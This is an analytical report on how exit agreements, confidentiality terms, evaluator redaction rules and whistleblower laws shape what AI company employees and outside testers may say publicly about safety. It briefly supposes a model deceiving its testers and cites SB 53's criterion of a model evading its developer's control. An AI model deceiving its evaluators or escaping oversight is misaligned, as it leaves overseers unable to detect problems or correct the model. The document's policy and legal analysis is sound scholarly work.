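On 1 August 2024, another senator, Chuck Grassley (2024), asked Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and requested copies of the new versions. The wording matters because OpenAI had promised to remove non-disparagement clauses only from its "standard" departure papers. That leaves room for one in a negotiated agreement, for example with a departing executive or someone settling a legal claim. Kwon's pledge to the senators covered people who worked for OpenAI then or earlier. Someone hired in 2025 would have to rely on the company's general policy and their own contract. Mutual non-disparagement clauses remain in force until they expire or both sides agree to end them, and OpenAI's 2024 statements gave no end date.

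OpenAI still enforces its confidentiality rules. In October 2026 it parted ways with three researchers who it said had broken company protocols for handling sensitive information, according to CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026). CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) reports that dismissed researchers said the firings would make safety staff afraid to raise concerns, and that the company defended its decision. The researchers' public criticism is consistent with OpenAI having dropped its standard non-disparagement clause, but it doesn't show what they were asked to sign when they left. Nolan (2026) concluded in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents.

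## Confidentiality and non-disparagement terms at other AI companies

OpenAI's reversal led people to ask what other AI companies made their staff sign. Anthropic has given the fullest answer, after a critic accused it of using secret agreements too. The public knows much less about the agreements at Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft, and most of what it knows comes from press reports and disputes with individual employees.

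### Anthropic's severance agreements

In July 2024 Oliver Habryka, who runs an online forum popular with AI safety researchers, wrote that Anthropic had asked at least some employees to sign non-disparagement agreements and keep them secret. He based this on private information that he said he could not share. He also wrote that Anthropic had offered at least one person a significant sum to sign, but that he knew of no threat to anyone's vested equity.

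Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic cofounder, replied in the same discussion that the company had never tied a non-disparagement agreement to vested equity, but had included non-disparagement terms by default in its severance agreements and in some employment contracts outside the United States. He wrote that this practice conflicted with the company's mission, and that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June.

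The financial pressure was probably much weaker than at OpenAI. If Anthropic had dismissed Lena and offered her three months' salary, or $75,000, to sign, she could have refused and lost only that money, which she had not yet earned. She would have kept her $3.75 million of vested equity. At OpenAI, refusing would have put that equity at risk, which is fifty times as much. Anthropic has not published the sums it offered, though, and someone with little vested equity and no new job might find a few months' pay hard to turn down.

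Anthropic's terms probably also applied to a smaller share of departing employees, because companies usually offer severance to people they dismiss or lay off. One person who left in mid-2023 said Anthropic had not offered them such an agreement. McCandlish did not say how many people had signed, or whether anyone who resigned had been offered an agreement. Under the contracts outside the United States, a new employee could avoid the clause only by negotiating it away or turning down the job.

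McCandlish wrote that anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement was free to say so, and he regretted that some earlier agreements had been "unclear on this point". A former employee who left in mid-2022 replied that their own agreement had explicitly barred them from discussing its terms or even its existence. They thought McCandlish might not have known about it. Anthropic then clarified that it did not deny offering confidential non-disparagement agreements, and that everyone was now free to mention theirs.

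The former employee's account is the better evidence, because they had signed the document and Anthropic did not contradict them. Anthropic therefore used at least one self-concealing agreement. The former employee had no clear evidence of others, but did not think they were the person Habryka had described. If they were right, there were at least two such agreements. The former employee also said Anthropic had not acted all that badly.

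McCandlish promised that Anthropic would not enforce past agreements against people who wanted to raise safety concerns. Under that promise, a former employee who had signed one could say that the company had rushed a model, but the promise would not clearly cover complaints about how managers treated staff or raised money. Anthropic released one former employee from the whole agreement, not only for safety matters. Someone asked whether it would still enforce the other agreements on other subjects, but got no clear answer in the discussion.

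Anthropic also said it would continue to honour its own non-disparagement and confidentiality obligations, such as those in mutual agreements. Read literally, this means the company will keep its promises not to criticise certain people, but it leaves unclear how far those people may criticise Anthropic on matters other than safety. OpenAI's release from non-disparagement terms had explicitly excluded people with mutual clauses, whereas McCandlish's exception for safety concerns applied to anyone who had signed a non-disparagement agreement.

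In October 2024 Anthropic added a similar commitment to its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. It promised not to use non-disparagement terms in a way that could discourage people from raising safety concerns publicly. The policy still allowed non-disparagement clauses, provided that signers were free to reveal that the clauses existed.

### Whether such severance terms are ordinary

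A startup founder defended Anthropic in the 2024 discussion. The founder had received two template severance letters, from a leading investor's HR team and a leading law firm, and both contained non-disparagement and confidentiality clauses. In the founder's view, companies include these clauses because dismissals get messy. A dismissed employee may know only part of the reason for the decision, and the company may be unable to answer criticism without risking a lawsuit or revealing details about other staff. Keeping the terms secret also stops other departing employees from demanding the same money.

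Anthropic's lawyers may have supplied a standard form that nobody thought hard about. But a clause copied from a template restricts a safety researcher just as much as one written for her. The law firm's version of the clause barred "false, disparaging or derogatory statements" to the media, industry groups, customers, and current or former employees.

The templates also impose more secrecy than the argument about costs justifies. A company that fears other leavers will demand the same payment can keep the amount confidential and still let Lena say that she has promised not to criticise the company. The startup founder thought a departing employee could probably have negotiated such an exception. But few people who have just lost their jobs would think to ask for it, and the outsiders who would benefit have no part in the negotiation.

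### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The best-known restrictions at Google DeepMind limit where people can work after they leave. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that the company used non-compete clauses to keep some staff in Britain from joining a rival for up to a year, in some cases on full pay. Google said it used the clauses selectively. A few weeks earlier, Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind research director who had moved to Microsoft, wrote that DeepMind staff contacted him every week in despair over their notice periods and non-competes.

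A non-compete doesn't forbid criticism, but someone leaving DeepMind in London would remain an employee throughout a long notice period. Because they would still have an employee's duties to the company, they might wait months before calling a launch irresponsible, and by then it may no longer be in the news. Whether DeepMind also puts non-disparagement clauses in its exit or severance papers is not public.

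Meta has enforced a non-disparagement clause, which OpenAI is not known to have done. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook, signed a severance agreement containing one when she left in 2017. In March 2025 she published *Careless People*, a critical memoir, and Meta took her to arbitration. An emergency arbitrator ordered her to stop promoting the book and stop disparaging the company until a full hearing. The arbitrator found that Meta would probably be able to show a breach of contract, but did not rule on whether the book was true.

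The order kept Wynn-Williams from giving interviews about her criticism of Meta, but it did not bind her publisher, which kept selling the book. The book became a bestseller. Louise Haigh, a British member of parliament, said that September that Wynn-Williams faced a $50,000 penalty for each breach. The case mostly concerns Facebook's conduct before the current AI boom and doesn't show what Meta's AI researchers sign today. Still, any who did sign such a clause would know that the company might act on it more than seven years later.

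At xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, the known disputes concern confidentiality. Benjamin De Kraker, who worked there, said in February 2025 that the company had told him to delete a post or lose his job. The post ranked xAI's unreleased Grok 3 model against competitors' models. He said xAI treated the mention of Grok 3 as a leak, even though Musk had already discussed the model publicly. De Kraker resigned. This is only his side of the dispute, but it shows how a company can use a confidentiality rule against an opinion that reveals almost nothing.

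xAI merged with Musk's rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. TechCrunch had reported two years earlier that SpaceX could exclude current and former employees from tender offers if it decided that they had acted dishonestly towards the company or broken its written policies. This resembles OpenAI's threat to block sales, except that it did not depend on signing an exit agreement. It is not publicly known whether SpaceX kept this power or used it against anyone from xAI, and xAI's own exit terms are not public either.

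Microsoft announced in June 2022 that its US separation and settlement agreements would no longer stop workers from disclosing conduct they believed to be illegal discrimination, harassment or retaliation, among other violations. It also dropped non-competes for most of its US staff. A former employee could therefore describe harassment at Microsoft, though the announcement would not help them describe a reckless but lawful decision to release a model. It is not publicly known whether Microsoft asks departing AI staff to promise not to criticise the company.

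### Whistleblowing policies

Companies also tell their staff how to report wrongdoing. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in July 2025 that OpenAI was the only one of seven developers to have published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI had released the policy in October 2024, after the controversy over its exit agreement. The policy covers reports made inside the company or to government agencies, and states that confidentiality agreements do not prevent them. It does not allow staff to give confidential information to journalists.

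Anthropic's 2024 procedure let current and former staff report breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy anonymously through an outside platform. An employee explained that reports went by default to the officer responsible for the policy, who was McCandlish at the time. Anyone who did not trust that officer could go to the board through Daniela Amodei, the company's president and the sister of its chief executive. When someone asked how staff would report a concern about the chief executive, the employee agreed that this might be uncomfortable and offered to suggest adding another board member.

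xAI's risk management framework of August 2025 mentions protection for employees who warn government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. Google, Meta and Microsoft publish general codes of conduct with channels for reporting misconduct. All these arrangements may help a company or a regulator learn of a problem. Even when they work well, the public may hear nothing.

### What outside evaluators may publish

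Companies increasingly invite outside evaluators to test their models and check their safety claims. These evaluators can see some of what employees see, and Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) specifies that they should hold no equity in the company they assess. But like employees, they accept confidentiality terms. METR sorts what it learns into six levels of secrecy (*How we protect confidential information*, 2026). At the strictest level, only the researchers directly involved may know which developer's unreleased model they are testing, and they refer to it by a codename.

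Until recently, AI companies controlled much of what the public learned from outside testing of their models. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI said it reported outside testers' findings "where possible and relevant" in its own system cards, the documents that accompany its models. METR also published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5 after OpenAI had reviewed it. Lucas Sato of METR wrote that the material removed was details of a checklist of assurances from OpenAI, some long extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said the removals did not affect METR's conclusions or tone, but added that METR had not intended the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

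For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR received several companies' most capable internal models and non-public information about how those companies used and monitored AI. METR wrote a private report for each company, and wrote the public version only after each company had approved what METR could disclose.

Anthropic's October 2026 arrangement gives METR more independence. Six METR staff work in the company's offices with what it calls employee-like access, and METR publishes the results. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that Anthropic cannot veto the results. However, the company can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings, according to *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (EconoTimes, 2026). Anthropic says that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some,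 such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Its other evaluators have narrower rights to publish.

Three weeks later, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic had no veto, but it could redact any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it was removing information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

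Readers therefore had METR's judgement without most of the evidence behind it. This matters more than usual because, as METR acknowledged, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. Another expert might have reached a different conclusion, but outsiders cannot check. METR saw far more than it had in the GPT-5 evaluation, but it also had to leave more out of its public account.

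The terms did not keep METR from criticising Anthropic. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning.

OpenAI had published its own principles that September. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), they would give companies time to fix problems before an assessor's findings came out and let them request redactions. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced OpenAI's agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

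Two of the four have explained their terms in some detail. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project on how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI does not pay Transluce for the project. Transluce controls the text of its report, but OpenAI may request redactions of non-public information. Disputes go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also receives the unredacted findings. The announcement does not specify who makes the final decision if Transluce and OpenAI still disagree.

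Transluce also agreed not to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one. If that model deceived its testers, Transluce could tell OpenAI and the board committee but not the public.

Apollo Research has six people working at OpenAI for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo also may publish information from a conversation with an OpenAI employee only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently.

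Suppose Lena works at OpenAI and tells Apollo that managers refused her team two more weeks of testing. If OpenAI won't confirm this and Apollo finds no other evidence, Apollo cannot publish it, though it may say that OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how that limits its conclusions. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. An employee who wanted to raise a concern discreetly would therefore have good reason not to approach Apollo at all.

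Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four assessors seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more people and that it expected to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme but thought it fell short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-like access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

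The two companies' redaction terms are fairly similar. Both companies can keep non-public evidence out of a report, and evaluators at both can tell readers when this affects their conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this right "meta-transparency" and treats it as an essential part of the agreement. Unlike a self-concealing contract, it lets readers at least learn that something is missing. The arrangements differ mainly in what evaluators can see and whom they can ask, and Anthropic's arrangement with METR looks considerably more open in those respects.

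Even evaluators with no financial stake in a company have a reason to stay on good terms with it. OpenAI, for example, decides whether Transluce gets more access, and the two haven't yet agreed on the details of a fuller assessment planned for early 2027.

### The terms compared

| Company | Restraint | What enforces it | May the signer disclose it? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Lifelong non-disparagement clause in exit agreements | Until May 2024, threats to vested equity and share sales; also damages | Not under the original terms | Most signers released in 2024; mutual clauses kept |
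| Anthropic | Non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements and some contracts outside the US | Loss of severance pay; a claim for breach of contract | Yes since July 2024; at least one agreement had forbidden it | Being removed from standard agreements since June 2024; not enforced against safety concerns |
| Google DeepMind | Long notice periods and non-competes for some staff in Britain | The employment contract, through the courts | No secrecy term publicly known | In use in 2025; non-disparagement terms unknown |
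| Meta | Non-disparagement clause in Wynn-Williams's 2017 severance agreement | Arbitration and financial penalties | The dispute made it public | Emergency order issued in March 2025; terms for AI staff unknown |
| xAI | Confidentiality rules | Threat of dismissal, by De Kraker's account | Unknown | Exit terms unknown |
| Microsoft | Confidentiality terms, with exceptions for some illegal conduct | Unknown | Unknown | Exceptions announced in 2022; non-disparagement terms unknown |
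| Anthropic's evaluator METR | Redaction of non-public information | Agreement with Anthropic | Yes | In use since October 2026 |
| OpenAI's outside assessors | Redaction; for Transluce, no results on internal-only models; for Apollo, limits on using staff conversations | Agreements with OpenAI, which also controls access | Yes, for Transluce and Apollo | Pilots announced in November 2026 |

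## What the law lets employees say despite a contract

The law overrides some of the promises in these agreements, depending mostly on whom the employee tells. US law protects employees fairly well when they tell a government agency that their employer has broken the law, whatever they have signed, but it mostly does not protect them when they give the same evidence to a journalist.

The law can protect an employee who speaks out despite a contract by making the contract term unenforceable, so that the company cannot win damages if she breaks it. It can also forbid retaliation, such as firing or demoting her. A company cannot fire someone who has already left, so a former employee depends more on whether the contract is enforceable and on what the company may do with her equity.

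### Whether OpenAI's exit terms would have held up

According to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the legal research institute LawAI, US law generally lets adults sign away any right they choose, unless the contract would violate an important public policy. That principle favoured OpenAI, but people who signed its exit agreement had two good objections to it.

A contract is normally valid only if each side gives the other something. Lena already owned her $3.75 million of equity when she left, so OpenAI offered her nothing new for a lifelong promise not to criticise it. She could also object that the rules she accepted on joining mentioned only a general release, not a ban on future criticism.

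OpenAI could have argued that the exchange took place at hiring, when Lena accepted units she could keep only by signing a release the company found acceptable. The signers probably had the better argument, because OpenAI's reading would have let it put almost any demand into the release. People with mutual clauses would have had a weaker case, because OpenAI had promised them something in return. No public ruling settles the matter. OpenAI dropped most of the clauses without any known attempt to enforce them, and its contract required disputes to go to private arbitration.

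Even a clause that a court would reject can keep someone quiet. Suppose Lena's lawyer puts the chance that OpenAI could enforce the agreement at 10%. Criticising the company would then cost her an expected $375,000 of equity, plus legal fees, with no financial gain. In March 2026 GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, reported that some federal agencies had warned that overly broad NDAs are unenforceable if they restrict reports of wrongdoing to the government. Citing the same report, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) say in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that such agreements still discourage reporting because employees do not know they are unenforceable.

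### Reporting lawbreaking to a regulator

Rule 21F-17 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the sale of shares, forbids anyone to impede a person from telling SEC staff about a possible securities violation. This includes threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. Sayidali and colleagues explain that a company can break the rule by imposing such an agreement, even if the agreement never silences anyone.

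By November 2024, the SEC had brought 32 cases over attempts to impede whistleblower reporting, with a record penalty of $18 million, according to The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *GAO Report Highlights Federal Protections for Whistleblowers*. The SEC imposed that penalty on J.P. Morgan Securities over agreements with its clients. A closer precedent for AI companies is the 2023 case against Monolith Resources, a private energy company that paid $225,000 because its separation agreements made departing employees give up whistleblower awards.

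In July 2024, news broke that OpenAI whistleblowers had complained to the SEC about the company's agreements. *The Urgent Case for the AI Whistleblower Protections*, by Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto, a law firm that represents whistleblowers, lists the main allegations. These include allegations that OpenAI used non-disparagement clauses with no exception for reports to the SEC, required employees to get its consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, and made them waive the payments that Congress created to reward whistleblowers.

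The exit agreement that Vox published supports only some of these allegations. It let signers give information to government agencies, so the allegations about consent and missing exceptions would have to be based on other contracts or earlier versions. But signers gave up any money that an agency might win for them, which looks much like the waiver in the Monolith case.

Even a successful complaint under Rule 21F-17 would help only with securities matters. Private companies must also be truthful to investors, so Lena could tell the SEC that hers had misled them about its safety testing. But she could not rely on the rule to report that managers had refused two more weeks of testing, unless the refusal made something they had told investors false.

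The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 also protects employees of listed companies who report shareholder fraud to federal agencies, Congress or a supervisor. Anthropic's staff gained this protection when the company went public in November 2026, and staff at Google, Meta and Microsoft have had it for years. Listed companies also publish more statements that employees can compare with what they see at work.

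For most frontier AI staff, the most important general protection is section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code. It bars employers from retaliating against employees who report what they reasonably believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law to the government or to someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

Lena may need to hand over secret documents to support her report. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act gives her immunity if she discloses a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She could give the California attorney general unpublished test results showing that the company had broken the law by lying to the public. She would not have this immunity if she sent the results to a newspaper.

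### Warning a regulator about a danger that breaks no law

All of these protections apply only to reports of lawbreaking, and a company can act recklessly without breaking any law. In *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, Bullock and Arnold (2025) imagine a company whose safety tests show that users can get a new model to plan cyberattacks that would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its staff think are easy to get around, publicly misdescribes the test results and releases the model. When Bullock and Arnold wrote, it was doubtful whether this was illegal, so an employee who warned the government might have had no remedy if the company fired her.

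California narrowed the gap with SB 53, a law on frontier AI that took effect in January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", companies that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million count as "large" and have extra duties. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* found in January that only OpenAI and xAI were publicly known to meet the computing threshold, and that only OpenAI counted as large. The list has almost certainly grown since then because companies have trained bigger models.

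SB 53 lets "covered employees" report a danger even if the company has broken no law. These are employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a model theft that leads to injury. An employee who tests models for dangerous abilities would very likely qualify. An engineer who protects the company's computers from intruders might too, but LawAI thinks a court may have to decide whom the definition covers. The law leaves out contractors, although AI companies often use them for safety testing.

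The danger must also be very large. A covered employee needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety, resulting from a "catastrophic risk". The law uses that term for a risk, both foreseeable and material, that a model will contribute substantially to a single incident in which more than 50 people die or suffer serious injury, or property damage exceeds $1 billion. The model must also do one of the following:

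- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The cyberattacks in Bullock and Arnold's example would not meet this threshold, both because the damage is far below $1 billion and because a human directs the model. Gantt, a Harvard law student who compared SB 53 with the proposed federal law, points to models that encourage emotional attachment and contribute to psychotic episodes. Such models might harm many people, but each in a separate incident. The threshold is also hard to apply in advance. If Lena thinks a model could help someone injure a crowd, she would have to judge whether it might injure 40 or 60 people before she knew whether the law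 protected her warning.

Another part of SB 53 may help Lena more. Large frontier developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk, and they must not make materially false statements about such risks. Breaking these rules is illegal, so any employee may report it under section 1102.5. If the company promised four weeks of testing before a launch in its framework and managers allowed two, Lena could report the breach without predicting any deaths. If the company promised only "appropriate testing", she would probably have no breach to report. Her protection therefore depends partly on how much the company chose to promise. This is a change from 2025, when Bommasani and colleagues observed that a company could violate its own safety policy without breaking any existing law.

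SB 53, as FindLaw publishes it, also forbids a frontier developer from adopting, enforcing or entering into a contract that prevents a covered employee from making these reports to the attorney general, a federal authority or the right people inside the company. It mentions employees but not former employees. The ban would fairly clearly cover an exit agreement Lena signed on her last day, but the law is less certain to protect a report she made a year later.

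A company that retaliates faces a fine of at most $10,000 per violation, less than 0.002% of a large developer's yearly revenue. A lawsuit is the more serious threat. Once an employee shows that her report contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have punished her anyway. If she wins, she can recover damages and legal fees.

Employees qualify for protection more easily in some other states. LawAI notes that Illinois protects any employee who in good faith reports a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety. But most of the largest American AI developers are in California.

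### The federal bill and European law

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act would bring a standard like Illinois's to the whole country. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced it in May 2025 with support from both parties. *Senators Coons, Grassley introduce AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Office of Senator Chris Coons, 2025) cites the chilling effect of severance agreements and NDAs as a reason for the bill. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report a violation of federal law, a security weakness that could let someone steal a model, or a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a regulator, the attorney general, Congress or a manager, and no contract could waive these rights.

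The bill would cover the cyberattack example because it sets no minimum death toll or dollar amount. But Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, object to the words "failure to appropriately respond" because a whistleblower would have to prove both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate. If Lena's managers refused more testing but added a filter that blocked some harmful requests, they could argue that the filter was an appropriate response. Gitau and colleagues want Congress to delete the phrase. They work for or with groups that campaign for stronger whistleblower laws, but their objection is serious and follows from the bill's wording.

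Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill does not expressly list taking back equity as retaliation. A court might decide that it is, or might find the value of private shares too speculative. The same doubt would apply if a company excluded a critic from a tender offer. They propose adding a sentence that names taking back equity as retaliation. They would also copy Rule 21F-17, so that a company could break the law just by imposing a silencing clause, even if no one had yet tried to report anything.

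The bill was still in committee in June 2026 (LegisLetter, *S. 1792*). That month Grassley and Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. On 23 July the Senate withdrew a motion to take up its version of the defence bill (BillTrack50). By mid-October the full House had passed its version, but the Senate's had passed only in committee (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). Congress was still working on the defence bill in early December, so the amendment did not yet protect anyone. The whistleblower section of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) did not protect anyone either, because the act is a discussion draft.

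European law gives employees more protection here than US federal law does. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, the EU's main AI law. It protects former employees and contractors as well as current staff, and a contract cannot waive its protections. Like US federal law, the directive protects only reports about breaches of law, but the AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. A reckless launch is therefore more likely to count as a breach in the EU than in the US. These rights take effect through the national laws of EU countries, so Lena could not count on them in San Francisco.

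Since the 1990s, Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act has protected workers who report that someone's health or safety is likely to be endangered, even if no one has broken the law. Any agreement that bars a protected report is void. A Google DeepMind researcher in London may therefore be freer to warn a regulator about a risky launch than a colleague doing the same job in California.

### What happens to a report to officials

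A protected report may never reach the public. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from California's public records law. From 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly summary of anonymised and aggregated information about the reports the office has reviewed. If an employee reports that managers cut a test short, the public might eventually learn only that an unnamed employee at an unnamed company raised a concern.

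Officials may also do little with a report. LawAI notes that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act when a company has broken no law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. A report is more likely to become public if it leads to a lawsuit or a published investigation, but even then the public sees mainly what officials choose to include or a court makes them disclose. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sent OpenAI an investigative subpoena around the start of October 2026 as part of an inquiry into cybersecurity incidents, according to Nolan.

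Employees can warn officials without the public knowing, which makes public silence harder to interpret. If ten researchers warned the attorney general about a company and only one of them also spoke to a newspaper, readers would know of one critic and could not tell the other nine from colleagues who had no concerns.

### Telling a manager or a colleague

California protects internal reports as well as reports to the government. Under section 1102.5, an employee may report lawbreaking to their manager or to another employee who has authority to investigate or correct it. SB 53 gives covered employees similar protection when they report catastrophic risk. Neither law covers reports to a friend on another team who has no authority over the problem, so the company could still punish an employee for showing that friend restricted test results.

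Large frontier developers must also run an internal channel where covered employees can report anonymously. The person who reports gets a monthly update, and the company's officers and directors see the reports and the company's responses at least every quarter, except those that accuse them personally. LawAI found a gap in the wording, which lets an employee use the channel if she believes in good faith that there is a danger but protects her from retaliation only if she also has reasonable cause for that belief. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could use the channel correctly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53 if the company punished her.

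The federal National Labor Relations Act gives most private-sector employees the right to talk and act together over their pay and working conditions, whether or not they belong to a union. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board considered severance agreements that a Michigan hospital had offered to 11 employees it was laying off. The agreements forbade them to disparage the hospital or reveal the terms. The board ruled that the hospital had broken the law simply by offering agreements with such broad clauses.

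On that reasoning, an AI company could not use severance pay to stop Lena from telling former colleagues what the company had offered her, or from complaining with them about how it treats staff who raise concerns. But the decision protects little speech about AI safety. The law excludes managers and supervisors, who are often best placed to describe a launch decision. It covers working conditions, so a warning that a model could harm the public would probably not be protected unless it was closely tied to how the company treated its staff. The law also does not protect maliciously false statements.

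The decision is not very secure either. A federal appeals court upheld the result in 2024 without deciding whether the board had been right to abandon its earlier, more permissive rule. In February 2025 the board's acting general counsel withdrew guidance that had interpreted the decision broadly. A later board can also overrule the decision.

### Telling an outside researcher

US law gives an employee little protection if she consults an independent safety researcher about a model that worries her, though this may be the person she most wants to ask whether the worry is justified. After OpenAI dismissed three researchers in autumn 2026 for allegedly sharing confidential information with a safety organisation, Charlie Bullock, a senior policy director at LawAI, said that California's whistleblower law covers disclosures to the government or inside the company. Nolan quotes him as saying that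 he knew of no law protecting disclosures to outside AI safety groups, and that there probably shouldn't be one. Bullock added that this did not settle whether the dismissals were right.

Twenty House Democrats later wrote to OpenAI asking it to protect its whistleblowers (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*). Their letter did not change which disclosures the law protects.

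LawAI's guide gives some reasons for Bullock's view, which he did not explain in his brief comment. If the law protected every disclosure about frontier models, a company could hire a competitor's employee to obtain the competitor's secrets. Public disclosure might also help criminals or foreign governments reproduce a dangerous ability. A government office can receive such information under secrecy rules, while a private group may have no legal duty to keep it safe and could have commercial ties.

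These reasons weigh heavily against protecting disclosures to any private group an employee chooses, but less against protecting only disclosures to approved organisations with confidentiality duties. AI companies already trust METR with secrets about unreleased models, so secure outside review is possible. Outside experts could also help where officials lack the technical knowledge to tell a real danger from a misunderstanding. But someone would have to decide which organisations qualified, and no US law has set up such a system.

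Outside researchers who find a problem themselves have even less protection. SB 53 does not cover evaluators, and Gitau and colleagues show that the federal bill would probably not cover many of them either. A METR researcher who tests a company's model works for METR, so she is neither the company's employee nor its contractor. If she told a regulator that the company had reported only its favourable test results, the company could then end METR's access. Gitau and colleagues propose covering anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public AI system under a written agreement.

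### Telling the press

A contract can restrict what employees tell journalists more than what they tell any other audience. California's whistleblower law does not protect employees who go to the press, and neither does the federal immunity for trade secrets. Lena's confidentiality agreement would therefore still apply if she told a reporter about the refusal to test, even if that refusal was dangerous.

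Under California's Silenced No More Act, in force since 2022, a separation agreement cannot stop an employee from telling a journalist or anyone else about unlawful acts in the workplace. These include harassment, discrimination and other conduct that the employee has reason to believe is unlawful. A non-disparagement clause in such an agreement must include a notice of this right. The law exempts some negotiated settlements of claims that an employee has already filed, and companies may still keep the amount they paid confidential.

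The act also requires employers to tell departing employees that they may consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. OpenAI's seven-day deadline was harsh, but it would have met that minimum in an ordinary week, so it probably did not violate this requirement.

It is less clear whether the act would cover a false public statement about a model's safety. Such a statement may be unlawful, but a court might not regard it as an act "in the workplace". The act would not cover a lawful decision to launch a model early.

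European law gives the press a larger role. Under the EU directive, someone may go public if she has reported a breach to the authorities and they have not taken appropriate action in time. She may also do so immediately if she reasonably believes the breach poses an imminent or manifest danger to the public, or that an official report would probably achieve nothing or bring retaliation. British law also protects some disclosures to the press if, among other conditions, the person acted reasonably and not for personal gain. Gitau and colleagues recommend a similar rule for the US that would protect public disclosure when other channels have failed or would be futile, or when the danger is serious and imminent.

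Without such a rule, the law affects what kind of information reaches American newspapers, as well as how much. A California statute protects a former employee who describes harassment at an AI company on the record. If she wants to describe a lawful but reckless launch, she has to leave out the confidential facts, speak anonymously or accept the risk that the company will sue.

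## How a cost on speaking distorts the record

American law gives a former employee little protection if she tells a newspaper about a lawful but reckless launch, so she has to decide whether speaking is worth the risk. The claim that contracts distort the public record concerns how hundreds of people make that decision. It rests on four premises:

- Non-disparagement clauses bind many leavers.
- A leaver who is bound is less likely to speak.
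- The clauses deter people less if they are angry or willing to lose money.
- Readers do not correct for the missing voices.

The claim needs the premise about readers because someone who knew which voices were missing could adjust for them.

### Doubts about who is bound and what deters them

Non-disparagement clauses probably bind fewer former employees now than in early 2024. Over 500 people may have signed OpenAI's exit agreement, but the company has released most of them, and Anthropic has been removing the clauses from its standard agreements. Judging by the public terms, the claim that these clauses distort the record is therefore much stronger for people who left OpenAI between 2019 and May 2024 than for people leaving now. For some people, the release came too late to matter much. A researcher who left in 2021 with a criticism of that year's launch could voice it in 2024, but few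 people might have cared by then.

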